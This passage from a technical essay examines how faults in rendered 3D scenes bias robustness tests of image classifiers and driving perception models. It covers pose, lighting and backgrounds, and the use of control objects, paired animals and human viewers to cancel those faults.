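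The averages can be misleading. BLIP recognised almost nothing, but its scores under all the factors lie within half a point of one another, which could be mistaken for perfect stability.

The reference renders exist. The default scene is a plain environment called SaltFlats, and the published settings include unrotated objects with their original textures, so anyone with the public dataset could calculate R0 and then the contrasts.

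Even without R0, we can compare two factors for the same model, provided that they share a reference condition. Subtracting one average from the other removes R0:

(mean R under pitch − R0) − (mean R under yaw − R0) = mean R under pitch − mean R under yaw

For Swin, this gives 35.3 − 56.9, or −21.6 points, so tipping an object forwards or backwards lowers accuracy more than turning it. The comparison slightly favours yaw, because one of the six yaw values is the unrotated view, while none of the six pitch values is. But even if Swin recognised every unrotated object, its average over the other five yaw values would be 48.3%, still 13 points above its score for pitch. Applying this result to photographs requires assuming that the rendering gap grows equally under yaw and pitch, which is doubtful because pitch exposes tops and undersides that yaw leaves hidden.

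The light scores are harder to interpret because the paper mentions seven light intensities, but the settings are seven colours: white, blue, green, red, cyan, magenta and yellow. A model that recognised everything in white light and nothing in coloured light would score 14.3%. Swin's 19.1% is therefore compatible with excellent performance in white light, and it does not measure performance in dim light.

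*PUG* also tested light in a different scene, Opera, so the light scores don't share a baseline with the other factors. CLIP averaged 4.3% across the lights, so it recognised at most 30% of the objects in Opera under white light, even if it got every coloured image wrong. It averaged 51.8% across the yaw values in SaltFlats, so Opera seems to have been hard for CLIP even with white light. The gap would have to be constant between white and coloured lamps to compare scores within Opera, and also between Opera and SaltFlats to compare light with the other factors.

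*PUG* does try to separate the effect of rendering from the effects of the factors. ResNet-101 recognised the object in at least one render for 148 of the 151 classes. The paper assumes that a classifier's failures on a class are probably due to the factors if it recognises objects in that class under other settings. This is weak evidence, because a class has several hundred renders on average, and a single success shows only that one object was recognisable in one scene. It doesn't measure the rendering gap at the reference condition or show that the gap stays constant.

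According to the dataset's documentation, the quality of the objects varies significantly, and nobody filtered out views in which something blocked the object. ResNet-101 scored 75.3% on coffee mugs, whereas ResNet-18 had recognised only 13.4% of the easy mug renders in 3DB. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of mug also matters. Blocked views are a particular problem for the background scores, because a background that hides half the object removes information that no classifier could recover.

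### Nine factors in one regression

Galella and colleagues used a regression with no reference condition. It estimated how strongly each of the nine scene settings was related to a classifier's margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. For the main analysis, they chose 100 classes that represent the variety of the full set.

For each combination of model and mesh, they standardised the margin by subtracting its average over the mesh's 5,000 renders and dividing by the standard deviation. They standardised the settings the same way, then fitted a linear regression. Because the sampling method left the settings almost uncorrelated, each coefficient is close to the plain correlation between a setting and the margin.

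Standardising removes both a constant gap between photographs and renders and a difference in scale. Suppose that, for one model and one mesh, rendering turns a margin of m on a photograph into a + bm on the matching render, where b is positive. Subtracting the average removes a, and dividing by the standard deviation removes b. The coefficients are therefore the same as they would have been on photographs, even if rendering lowers all the margins and squeezes them together.

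But a and b must be constant across settings and, as in any crossed design, across combinations of settings. If the renderer renders distant objects poorly, a falls with distance, and the regression estimate includes that fall as sensitivity to distance.

Standardising also removes the size of the effect. Two models can have the same coefficients even if one has a margin that varies between 10 and 12, so it never makes a mistake, and the other has a margin that varies between −1 and 1, so it often does. In the worst case, scarves, no model recognised the object in any of the 5,000 renders, although the meshes had passed the earlier search for a recognisable view. The regression still yields coefficients for scarves, but they describe how wrong the classifiers were, not when they failed.

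Across the 20 models, camera distance had the largest coefficient on average, and margins fell as the camera moved away. Camera roll and elevation and background saturation also mattered considerably, while the power and direction of the light mattered less. Elevation became more important when the researchers allowed for curved effects. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest predictors for every model.

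The ranking depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose, which were 1 to 8 units for distance and 0.1 to 1 for light power. Suppose the margin falls by one point for each unit of distance and rises by two points between the dimmest and brightest light. Distance then changes the margin by seven points over its range, so its standardised coefficient is 3.5 times as large as that of light power. If distance had ranged only from 1 to 3 units, the two coefficients would have been equal in size. We can conclude that light mattered less than distance over these ranges, but not that lighting is a minor problem in general.

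ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet differed markedly in their sensitivity to light power and background saturation, even though their accuracy was almost identical on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and similar on the renders. A single accuracy score hides such differences, and an average over 20 models can hide them too.

Galella and colleagues attribute the importance of distance and elevation to ImageNet, whose photographs presumably include few objects at such distances and angles. This is plausible, but they did not count such photographs. Lost detail may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect of distance, since an object at eight units covers roughly one sixty-fourth of the area that it covers at one unit. The same loss would occur in a photograph and would make the object harder for any observer to recognize.

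The paper offers its dataset for comparing models' sensitivity in a reproducible setting, not for measuring absolute robustness in deployment. This limit is sensible because the analysis contains no photographs and discards the size of each effect. Even comparing models, however, requires the renderer's faults to affect every model equally.

### Tests of multimodal models

Recent tests of multimodal models, which take both images and text, often require more than naming an object. *Ultimate3D* (2026) tests whether models can tell which way an object faces and where the camera is. LLaVA-1.6-13B answered 16.1% of the orientation questions correctly, and 72.4% after further training on synthetic images made for the task. Before such training, at least one model often refused to answer, so some of the low scores don't reflect poor vision. A model could also fail these questions and still recognise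 objects in unusual poses, such as an upside-down mug.

*MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views of a 3D scene. In one of its main settings, accuracy ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows how quickly scores from older models go out of date. On a different collection of 3D objects and scenes, some models scored higher and others scored lower. The new scenes may have been harder for reasons unrelated to rendering, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a change in the images affects all models equally.

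The rotated-object experiment by Ollikka and colleagues is closer to the older audits. Gemini 1.5 Flash did very well in it but only had to choose between two names, so the result doesn't show how well current models do when they can choose any label.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also varies pose and light, in simulated scenes given to robot-control models. It changes the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and the camera's position, moving it up to twice as far away. It can also switch shadows off, which has no obvious counterpart in photographs because a real lamp that lights an object from one side also casts a shadow. Without matching photographs, the rendering gap has no definite value, so the constant-gap assumption cannot be applied.

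*LCLA* (2026), a study of following navigation instructions, reports a default condition for light and camera height. Its table gives the percentage of successful runs with two alternative image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for the rest of the system.

| Encoder | Default | Very low light | Very high light | Camera 20 cm lower | Camera 20 cm higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 77.1 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 65.4 | 72.4 |
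| CLIP | 62.5 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 56.4 | 57.4 |

In *LCLA*, SigLIP had a higher success rate than CLIP in every condition, but it lost more points than CLIP in five of the six changed conditions. It lost 12.5 points in very low light, against 8.7 for CLIP, and 11.7 points with the lower camera, against 6.1. Both losses were also larger than CLIP's as a ratio and in log-odds. The paper concludes that stronger encoders such as SigLIP are substantially more robust to changes in viewpoint and light, but SigLIP's advantage came from a higher starting level. Readers can tell this only because the study published the baseline.

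## How rendering faults grow at unusual poses and under extreme lighting

Audits of pose, lighting and background all require the rendering gap to stay constant, but many rendering faults reduce accuracy more at some factor values than at others. The reduction depends on how many objects show the fault and how many of those the model would have recognised in photographs. Suppose 30% of the mugs in a test have a badly modelled underside, which the camera can't see from the side. From below, the model would recognise half of these mugs in photographs but recognises none of them in renders. The fault then lowers accuracy by 15 points from below and has no effect from the side, so the renders exaggerate the effect of the view by the same amount. If the model would have recognised only a fifth of these mugs in photographs from below, the fault could lower accuracy by at most 6 points.

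A rendering fault therefore lowers accuracy most where the mesh is poor but a photograph would still be easy for the model. Where the model would get nearly all photographs wrong too, the fault can lower accuracy only slightly. If it also lowers accuracy at the reference condition, the accuracy gap between the two conditions can shrink.

### Bad renders and hard scenes

Some of the lights in Ruiz and colleagues' kitchen were strong enough to overexpose the objects. Cameras can overexpose photographs too, so this is not necessarily a rendering fault. Suppose a mug's surface comes out at 30% of the brightest value an image can store, and its printed pattern at 20%. With a lamp five times as strong, the values would be 150% and 100%, so both would become pure white and the pattern would disappear. A security camera with a fixed exposure would also lose the pattern, so the render would be right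 for that camera. A phone would probably shorten its exposure and keep the pattern, so for a model meant for phones, the missing pattern is a fault that makes the drop in accuracy look too large.

The gap under strong light therefore has no definite value until the tester decides which camera the renders should imitate and how to tone-map them. Tone mapping compresses the wide range of computed brightness into the range of an ordinary image. A gentle curve keeps some detail in bright areas that a simple cut-off would remove.

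Rüter (2026), in *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, a dissertation published by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses two terms from earlier research. A content gap is a difference in what the images show, such as taller houses or fewer cars. An appearance gap is a difference in style, for example from poor textures or a limited renderer. Both gaps are a nuisance for the networks Rüter studies, which learn from renders and then work on photographs. In a stress test, the tester changes the content on purpose, and only the effect of the appearance gap needs to stay constant.

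### Undersides, scans and painted-in highlights

Hand-made meshes are weakest on the sides their makers neglected. The back of a microwave, for example, may lack vents, labels or a cable. Scans made by photogrammetry, in which software builds a textured mesh from overlapping photographs of a real object, have other weak spots. *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* (Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues, 2023), a study that involved professional 3D artists, describes the usual faults. Holes appear where the photographs missed part of the object and in shiny, black or featureless areas. Too few photographs can leave the surface bumpy, and blurred photographs or wrongly estimated camera positions produce a smeared or doubled texture. If the object stood on a table throughout the scan, no photograph shows its base, so the mesh's base is missing or guessed.

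Most of these faults are worst on the sides with the fewest photographs, and a pose test often turns those sides towards the camera. The faults should therefore widen the gap and make the effect of pose look too large.

Light from the scan can also end up in the texture. If a mug was scanned beside a window, its texture may include a white streak on one side. This looks right while the virtual lamp is on that side too. When the tester turns the mug, the streak turns with it, whereas a real highlight would keep facing the light. After half a turn, the mug has a bright streak on its dark side. Moving the lamp produces the same mismatch, so this fault can bias lighting tests as well as pose tests.

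### Graded faults in a digital twin

To measure how much such faults matter, Sudhakar and colleagues built a digital twin of a lab table with household objects on it, matching the lamps, camera angles and surroundings to real photographs. They added one fault at a time, then trained an object detector on 1,000 renders of each object and tested it on photographs. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, names them correctly and draws accurate boxes around them. Detectors trained on clean renders averaged 81.9 on photographs of the same lab table and 67.2 on photographs of the objects in varied settings. The table shows how many points the score fell at the worst level of each fault, averaged over ten training runs.

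| Fault in the training renders | Points lost, lab table | Points lost, varied settings |
|---|---|---|
| Holes | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Blurred texture | 10.9 | 22.3 |
| Bumpy mesh | 16.3 | 46.9 |
| Harsh light, imitating baked-in highlights | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Light at a tenth of normal exposure | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The same fault could have very different effects in the two sets of photographs. Holes hardly affected scores on the lab table but lowered them by 12 points in varied settings, where poses, distances and backgrounds differed. Harsh light lowered scores less in the varied settings than on the lab table. The two sets may also differ in other ways, but these results make it unlikely that a fault usually has the same effect under all conditions.

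The sizes of the losses don't carry over to stress tests, because these detectors were trained on renders and tested on photographs, and a stress test does the reverse. A detector trained on bumpy meshes can learn the wrong cues. In the supplementary materials to *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, heat maps suggest that one such detector relied on the top of a pitcher, while detectors trained on most other renders relied on its handle. A model trained on photographs has already learned about handles, so a stress test measures whether it can still recognise one in a bumpy render. Training can also make a fault harmless, as severe bumps in half of the training renders caused no loss on the lab table when the other half were clean. A model trained on photographs hasn't had that exposure to bumpy renders before a stress test.

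Sudhakar and colleagues cut the holes in flat, plain areas of the lab table, to match what they saw in real scans. The small loss from those holes therefore doesn't show that mugs rendered without bottoms would also cause only a small loss.

The differences between objects are more likely to carry over. Severe bumps lowered the pitcher's score from 90.4 to 4.7 but left the pudding box at 85.8, slightly above its score with clean renders. Under harsh light, the pitcher stayed above 90, but the pudding box fell to 4.8 because the detectors mistook almost every pudding box for a gelatin box. In a stress test with 20 objects, two such failures that occur only in views from above would lower accuracy by 10 points.

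### Reconstructed streets away from the recorded path

Some tests use scenes reconstructed from photographs, without hand-made meshes. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns the colour and density of every point in a space, and Gaussian splatting represents the space as many soft coloured blobs. Both methods adjust the scene until its renders match the photographs. But many different scenes can match the same photographs, especially if they were all taken from a car driving down one lane.

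If the reconstruction puts a traffic sign 22 metres ahead when it is really 20 metres ahead, the sign can still look perfect from the original camera position, because a slightly larger sign slightly further away gives the same image. But when the virtual camera moves sideways, the sign shifts too little. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it is about 5 pixels out of place after 1 metre and 14 pixels after 3 metres. *ViSE* (2025) reports that beyond the recorded views, both kinds of reconstruction often show major geometric distortions and unrealistic textures.

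*Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2024) measured this decline by comparing renders with real photographs from the new viewpoints. For standard Gaussian splatting, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, fell from 21.2 decibels at views close to the recorded ones to 15.0 at views that were both shifted and rotated, so the squared error per pixel roughly quadrupled. *WildCity* (2026) describes renders from two earlier methods at 1, 3 and 5 metres from the path. Buildings blurred, the ground broke up and stray fragments floated in the air, and these faults worsened with distance.

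The newest methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) reports the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Its FID rose from 12.8 on the recorded path to 52.7 when the view shifted by 2 metres and 63.8 at 3 metres. Some of this rise may not come from rendering faults, because a street looks different from the next lane. Comparing the method with its predecessor avoids that problem, since both rendered the same shifted views. The predecessor's FID at 2 metres was 61.9, so about 9 points of its score came from faults that better reconstruction could remove.

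A worse image does not necessarily lead to more mistakes, so testers also need results from perception models. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) reconstructed recorded drives, moved the virtual car sideways and adjusted the correct answers to match its new position. They tested three object detectors and MapTRv2, which draws a map of the road. All four models had received extra training on images with imitation NeRF faults to make them less sensitive to the real ones. The scores are again mean average precision.

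| Model | Photographs, recorded path | Renders, recorded path | Renders, 1 m away | Renders, 2 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 30.9 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| PETR | 35.5 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| BEVFormer | 35.6 | 32.3 | 29.6 | 26.9 |
| MapTRv2 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 51.5 | 39.6 |

Every score fell as the car moved away. Without photographs from the shifted positions, we can't tell how much of the fall is gap drift. Lindström and colleagues point out that a shifted view may be harder in itself, for example because a parked car hides part of an object, and that this effect is hard to separate from poor rendering.

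MapTRv2 had the smallest gap on the recorded path, only 1.4 points, but the largest drop at other views. A small gap at the reference condition is therefore weak evidence that the gap will stay small elsewhere. The same caution applies to results such as those in *NeuroNCAP* (2024), where one driving model detected objects almost as well in replayed drives as in the original images and another lost about 3 points. Memorization may explain part of MapTRv2's drop, because many of the test streets were close to its training streets. Without this overlap, its score fell only from 25.7 to 19.2.

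A further experiment partly separates information missing from the images from other causes of low scores. Turning the virtual car by 90 degrees lowered MapTRv2's score from 56.0 to 6.8. After Lindström and colleagues added rotated renders to its training, it scored 35.6 at that angle, so the images must have contained much of what the model needed. The extra training may have taught it about roads seen from the side, about the faults in such renders, or both. The researchers lean towards the first explanation for part of the drop, partly because the renders did not look noticeably worse at larger angles.

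In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one driving model's score for labelling the road layout fell from 46.0 on real views to 37.6 on synthetic ones. The synthetic views come from different positions, so here too the 8.4-point fall combines the rendering gap with the effect of the new views.

Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, identified one rendering fault without photographs from the new positions. They rendered views 1, 2 and 3 metres to either side of the recorded path and used a detailed 3D map to calculate where each traffic sign should appear. In renders made with ReconDrive, signs were further out of place at larger shifts, and the detector missed signs that were clearly visible in the original photograph. The misplacement must be a rendering fault because the map gives the true position.

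Their score measures recognition less clearly, because a sign counts as found only if the detector's box overlaps the calculated box closely enough. If a sign of the right size is more than a third of its width too far left or right, it counts as missed even when the detector recognises it. Such an error would hardly affect a classifier naming a mug in the middle of an image.

One remedy is to photograph the same street from the neighbouring lane, which a single car can do only by making a second pass. A rig with cameras in both lanes would need to be 3 or 4 metres wide, so for *Para-Lane*, Ni, Du and colleagues (2025) drove each lane separately and aligned the recordings afterwards. The dataset covers 25 stretches of road, each about 150 metres long. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) instead compares detections in renders with those in real images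 from another camera, which limits the test to views that a camera recorded.

### Searching for the worst view

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) used NeRFs of single objects to search for the views most likely to fool a classifier. Such a search favors any view that causes an error, whatever the reason, so it can also lead to the views the NeRF renders worst. The researchers tried to prevent this by searching for a range of bad views around each object. They reasoned that a rendering fault is unlikely to fool the classifier throughout the range.

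For 100 virtual objects, the researchers could check the result against the 3D models used to train the NeRFs. The paper calls images of these models "real", although they are also renders. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of these images from ordinary viewpoints. The table gives its error rates at each object's worst view.

| What the search could change | Wrong on NeRF images | Wrong on images of the original models |
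|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 67% | 46% |
| Camera rotation | 96% | 92% |
| Both | 98% | 91% |

NeRF faults added 21 points to the error rate when the camera could only shift, but 7 points or fewer when it could rotate. With rotation, ResNet-50 already misclassified at least 91% of renders of the original 3D models, so faults could add at most 9 points, and the smaller increase doesn't show that the NeRFs were better at rotated views. The comparison also can't detect flaws in the original models, because the NeRFs reproduce those flaws.

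In a check on photographs, Dong and colleagues filmed eight real objects, each from around its worst view, and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven objects, including a keyboard and a toy-sized school bus, but none of the frames for the eighth, an orange. This is good evidence that the search finds real weaknesses, but weaker evidence of how large they are, because 100 frames of one keyboard are little more than a single observation.

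The researchers also published ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 NeRF images of such views. None of 40 classifiers scored above 50% on it, although most scored 70–80% on ordinary views. The drop probably overstates the effect of viewpoint, especially for ResNet-50, because the researchers searched for views whose NeRF images ResNet-50 classified badly.

### Light that the renderer leaves out

Most rendering faults at unusual poses make the images too hard for the model. Lighting faults can equally make them too easy, because a renderer may omit effects that degrade real photographs.

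| Fault | Worst when | Likely effect on the measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| Grain from path tracing | Little light reaches the object directly | Too large |
| No light bouncing off walls and tables | The lamp is to one side or behind | Too large |
| No sensor noise | The scene is dark | Too small |
| No glare or lens flare | A lamp shines towards the camera | Too small |
| Coarse shadows | The lamp is low | Uncertain |

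Path tracing estimates each pixel by averaging random light paths, and quadrupling the number of paths halves the grain. In a room lit only through a half-open door, few paths reach the lamp, so a tester who uses the same number of paths for every scene gets grainier images there. Dimming a lamp doesn't increase the grain relative to the brightness, because every path carries proportionally less light.

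Dimming a real lamp makes a photograph noisier unless the exposure gets longer, because each pixel collects fewer photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has random noise of about 1%, and one that collects 100 has about 10%. Dimming a virtual lamp adds no noise to the render, so a test that only lowers lamp power is likely to underestimate the real loss of accuracy.

This limits what we can learn from Sudhakar and colleagues' result for dim light. Training on renders at a tenth of the normal exposure lowered their detectors' performance by less than a point, which they suggest may be because networks normalise brightness. But a photograph taken at a tenth of the light would also have about three times as much noise relative to its brightness, and they did not test on dim photographs.

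Research on training data confirms that missing camera effects matter. Rüter's review describes a comparison of KITTI, a set of real driving images, with a virtual copy that contained almost no noise. A single measure of noise was enough to tell the two apart. In another study in the review, blur, sensor noise, colour shifts and other camera effects each improved a detector when added to its synthetic training images. However, the review includes a study in which graphics settings made only a small difference, so a visible flaw does not always lower accuracy.

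Glare is harder to add afterwards because it depends on where the lamps are. Lindström and colleagues excluded night scenes and heavy rain from their tests because no neural rendering method for driving could handle lens flare and water spray. Their gap figures therefore apply only to daytime scenes without heavy rain. A tester who rendered night scenes would get images without the flare that makes oncoming headlights a problem for real cameras.

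Many game engines save time by approximating shadows. They use a grid, called a shadow map, to record which surfaces the lamp can reach, and reuse it for every pixel. Each grid cell covers more ground as the lamp gets lower, 1.2 times as much at an elevation of 60 degrees as with the lamp directly overhead, and 5.8 times as much at 10 degrees. Shadows can then become jagged or detach from the object. A jagged edge might mislead a classifier, but a faint or missing shadow might help it by leaving the outline clear, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

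Rüter's experiments suggest that these faults affect some networks more than others. Among more than 1,700 model variants trained on synthetic images, performance on photographs varied widely and depended strongly on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Randomly altering colours during training helped significantly, which suggests that colour differences are an important part of the gap. These networks were also trained on renders, so the results cannot be used to rank models trained on photographs. But they are another reason to doubt that two models have equal gap drift, particularly in a test that uses coloured lamps.

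### Objects pasted into a scene

A plain white background hides many rendering faults. Product photographs often have no visible shadow, so a rendered mug floating on white looks much like a photograph. A real mug on a pavement darkens the ground where they touch. A rendered mug in front of a panorama casts no contact shadow unless the tester adds a surface to catch one, because the panorama is only a distant picture. This fault appears only when the panorama replaces the white background, so it will probably make the background's effect look too large.

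Reflections have a similar problem. A real steel kettle reflects the table under it, but a rendered kettle lit by a panorama reflects only distant surroundings. This may help explain why Leclerc and colleagues found weaker agreement between renders and photographs for metal objects. If the lighting and the backdrop come from different sources, the highlights may also be on the wrong side of the object.

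Other compositing faults can make the object too easy to find. In a 360-degree panorama 4,096 pixels wide, a camera with a 40-degree field of view covers only about 455 pixels across. Enlarged to fill an image 1,024 pixels wide, this background looks blurred behind a sharp mug. Rüter lists unnaturally sharp edges among the flaws that people may overlook but that can still affect a network. A sharp outline against a blurred background could help a classifier separate the mug from the clutter.

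Leclerc and colleagues found that backgrounds with more edges made the mug harder to recognise. If the panoramas were blurrier than real photographs of the same places, clutter may lower accuracy more in real scenes than it did in their renders.

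## Control comparisons inside the simulator

A blurry panorama affects every object in front of it. If a tester renders two objects in the same panorama and subtracts one object's score change from the other's, any fault that lowers both scores by the same number of points cancels out. This second subtraction needs no photographs. The rendering gap can change with the scene, as long as it changes by the same amount for both objects.

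### Cows on sand, camels on grass

Suppose a classifier has these invented scores on rendered animals.

| | Grass | Sand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 90% | 60% | −30 |
| Camel | 65% | 85% | +20 |

The two changes differ by 50 points. The algebra is the same as for comparing two models, with two animals in their place:

ΔR(cow) − ΔR(camel) = [ΔP(cow) − ΔP(camel)] − [Δg(cow) − Δg(camel)]

If bad lighting in the sand scene lowers each animal's score by 10 points, then on photographs the cow would lose 20 points instead of 30, and the camel would gain 30 instead of 20. The difference between the two changes would still be 50 points.

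A background shortcut would produce this interaction. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier may treat the ground as evidence. Moving both animals to sand then removes a helpful cue for the cow and adds one for the camel. A fault common to both animals would instead push both scores in the same direction. Leclerc and colleagues' mug panoramas could not distinguish a background shortcut from a common fault, because the test had no second object that should have done better outdoors. The interaction also doesn't depend on the choice of scale, since no order-preserving scale can turn a fall and a rise into equal changes.

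But the subtraction also removes real effects that both animals share, such as the effect of glare from sunlit sand. It doesn't show how much of the 50 points comes from the cow and how much from the camel. A tester who wants to know how many cows a classifier will miss on beaches still needs the constant-gap assumption.

The new assumption is that the sand scene's faults lower the scores for both animals equally. This could fail if, for example, the cow's legs sink through the surface of the sand while the camel's feet rest on it, so that only the cow's score drops. *The Power of Light* (2026), a study of synthetic training images for detecting industrial parts, describes a rendering effect that also varied by object. Weak indirect light caused failures only when the background was cluttered, and the effect was stronger for the Cabin, a small, many-sided component, than for larger ones.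 The size of an effect on training doesn't carry over to stress tests, but a similar fault in a stress test could be mistaken for a shortcut.

Camouflage could also cause the interaction. A sandy-brown cow is harder to see on sand in photographs as well as in renders, so the effect would be real but would not be evidence of a shortcut.

### What the crossed layout allows

The animal images in *PUG* suit this test well. The animals include cattle and a camel, and the scenes include Grass, DryGrass, Desert and Beach. The design is fully crossed, with 48 renders of every animal in every scene. One of the four textures is asphalt, so a tester can control for camouflage by repeating the comparison with both animals covered in asphalt. That leaves 12 renders of each animal in each scene.

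A design that starts from a cow on grass and changes one thing at a time produces a cow on sand and a camel on grass, but never a camel on sand. Without a score for the camel on sand, the tester can't calculate how the camel's accuracy changes from grass to sand. This problem arises only if the animal counts as one of the factors. The ImageNet part of *PUG* changes one scene setting at a time, but its 122 images per object are enough to cover all 64 backgrounds. If every object does appear in all of them, a tester could compare two objects across two backgrounds there too, but only at the default size and texture, so the asphalt check would be impossible.

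*PUG* has only one cattle mesh and one camel mesh, so even 48 renders per scene are weak evidence about cows in general. Comparing many desert animals with many grassland animals would be more convincing, as would using several sandy scenes. The tester should also choose the pairs in advance. With 70 animals and 64 scenes, there are almost five million ways to pick two of each, and some will show a large interaction by chance.

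Testers can use empty scenes to predict the result of the crossed test. *Corner Cases* (2025) looked for classes with strong background cues by erasing the main object from photographs, filling in the hole and measuring how often a ConvNeXt classifier still gave the right label. The classifier could often name snorkels, bobsleds and volleyballs, among other classes, from the surroundings alone. In a simulator, the tester can delete the animal. If the classifier ranks "camel" above "ox" (ImageNet has no plain "cow" class) for an empty desert and reverses them for an empty meadow, the tester can predict the sign of the crossed test's result. This assumes that the classifier uses the background the same way when an animal is present, which may not hold if a clearly visible animal outweighs the background.

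*PUG* also reports that, in nine vision-language models, changing the background moved the internal representations of different animals in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means parallel). A background could still affect accuracy differently for different animals. Shifting both the cow and the camel towards "camel", for example, could make the cow harder to recognise and the camel easier.

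Researchers have built similar layouts by editing images. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a benchmark for CLIP models, pairs each of 33 classes, including the Arabian camel and the great white shark, with every one of its water, snow, forest, desert and indoor backgrounds. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports an average version of the interaction, called the background gap. Each test image contains an object cut from one photograph and pasted onto the background of another. The gap is accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class minus accuracy with backgrounds from other classes. Both accuracies come from pasted images, so the harm from pasting cancels if it lowers both equally. But a cow cut from one meadow will usually match the light and colours of another meadow better than those of a harbour, so pasting may lower accuracy more on the harbour, which would enlarge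 the gap.

### Balls and other symmetric objects

A plain ball looks the same from every side, so turning it should not change a classifier's answer. If the score does change, something other than pose must be the cause. A ball can therefore serve as a control object. The tester applies the same camera and lamp changes to a ball and a mug, then subtracts the ball's change in accuracy from the mug's.

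In the random-pose test by Alcorn and colleagues, Inception-v3 was wrong at most 5% of the time on the soccer balls but almost half the time on the volleyball and the ping-pong ball. Many of its wrong answers for the last two were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. The researchers could not tell whether the model did well on the soccer balls because of their distinctive black and white pattern or because their training photographs were more varied. The results differ too much for one ball to represent all round objects.

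The ball is most useful in lighting tests. If the renderer makes every surface too dark when the lamp moves to the side, the classifier does worse on both the ball and the mug, and subtraction removes the shared drop. This adds the assumption that the fault affects both shapes equally. The assumption fails if the renderer leaves out bounced light, because light reflected between the inner walls brightens the inside of a real mug, and a ball has no such walls. The rendered mug would be too dark while the ball looked right, and the tester would blame the classifier for the difference.

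A ball cannot control for the mug's unfinished base, because a ball has no unfinished side. The model's score for the ball stays level as the camera moves below it, so subtracting the ball's change leaves the effect of the mug's blank base in the result. To measure that effect, the tester could finish the base and run the test again with both versions of the mug.

Vases and bowls are symmetric only about a vertical axis, so they can serve as controls when an object turns but not when it tips over. They can also reveal lighting that a scan recorded in the texture. If a vase's score changes as it turns under a fixed lamp, the cause could be a white streak left in the texture by the scan's lighting, since turning the vase doesn't change its visible shape.

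The choice between percentage points and odds matters here too. Suppose moving the lamp lowers a ball's accuracy from 95% to 90%. That is a fall of only 5 percentage points, but the same odds ratio would take a mug from 60% to about 41%, a fall of 19 points. Subtracting the ball's 5 points would leave 14 points of apparent weakness, all due to the lamp. Choosing a ball whose starting accuracy is close to the mug's avoids most of this problem.

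### People as a control

If people can name the object in a render, the change of pose or light has not destroyed the information needed to recognise it. Ollikka and colleagues give the most detailed comparison between people and models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Viewer | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
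| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. They then saw half a second of flickering coloured noise, meant to interrupt further processing, and chose between two names. Afterwards they viewed the same images for as long as they liked, 2 seconds on average, with both names on the screen from the start. The earlier glimpse probably helped little, but the names may have helped more, because a viewer who knows that a puzzling shape is either a stretcher or a matchstick can check it against both.

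When people had unlimited time to choose between two names, they did well enough to rule out lost information as the main problem, but only for that task. They might not have picked "stretcher" from a thousand labels, as a classifier must in most audits. A tester who wants to explain failures on the full ImageNet task should give people a longer list or let them answer freely.

The control also assumes any rendering fault that reduces the network's accuracy would reduce a person's too, which is doubtful for fine detail. For instance, speckle from path tracing might make a network mistake a steel kettle for a strainer when a person would still recognize it.

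The pattern of errors doesn't settle the matter. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on rotated images that EfficientNet had named correctly and 54.2% on those it had got wrong, while people did about equally well on both sets. Ollikka and colleagues also measured how often two viewers were right or wrong on the same images, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

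Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of images by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agreed on 79%, κ would be 0.5. By this measure, the classifiers agreed with one another significantly more than with people who had 40 milliseconds to view each image, although average scores on rotated images were similar. The shared errors could come from views that are hard for networks in general or from a rendering fault that affects all the classifiers.

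Gemini's high scores on the same images are some evidence against a serious fault in the renders. But the 3D models were available online, and Ollikka and colleagues warn that Gemini may have been trained on them.

### Networks trained on renders

A network trained on renders has already seen the renderer's style, so if it fails on some backgrounds, unfamiliar rendering can't be the reason. If it recognises a mug from above, the renders contain enough information for a network to do so, which human success on the same images doesn't directly show.

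*PUG* includes such a test. A ResNet-50 trained on the animals in 50 of the scenes reached more than 99% accuracy on its training images and 80% in the other 14 scenes. Accuracy was much lower when the network trained on only 30 scenes. New backgrounds can evidently cause many errors even when the same software made all the images.

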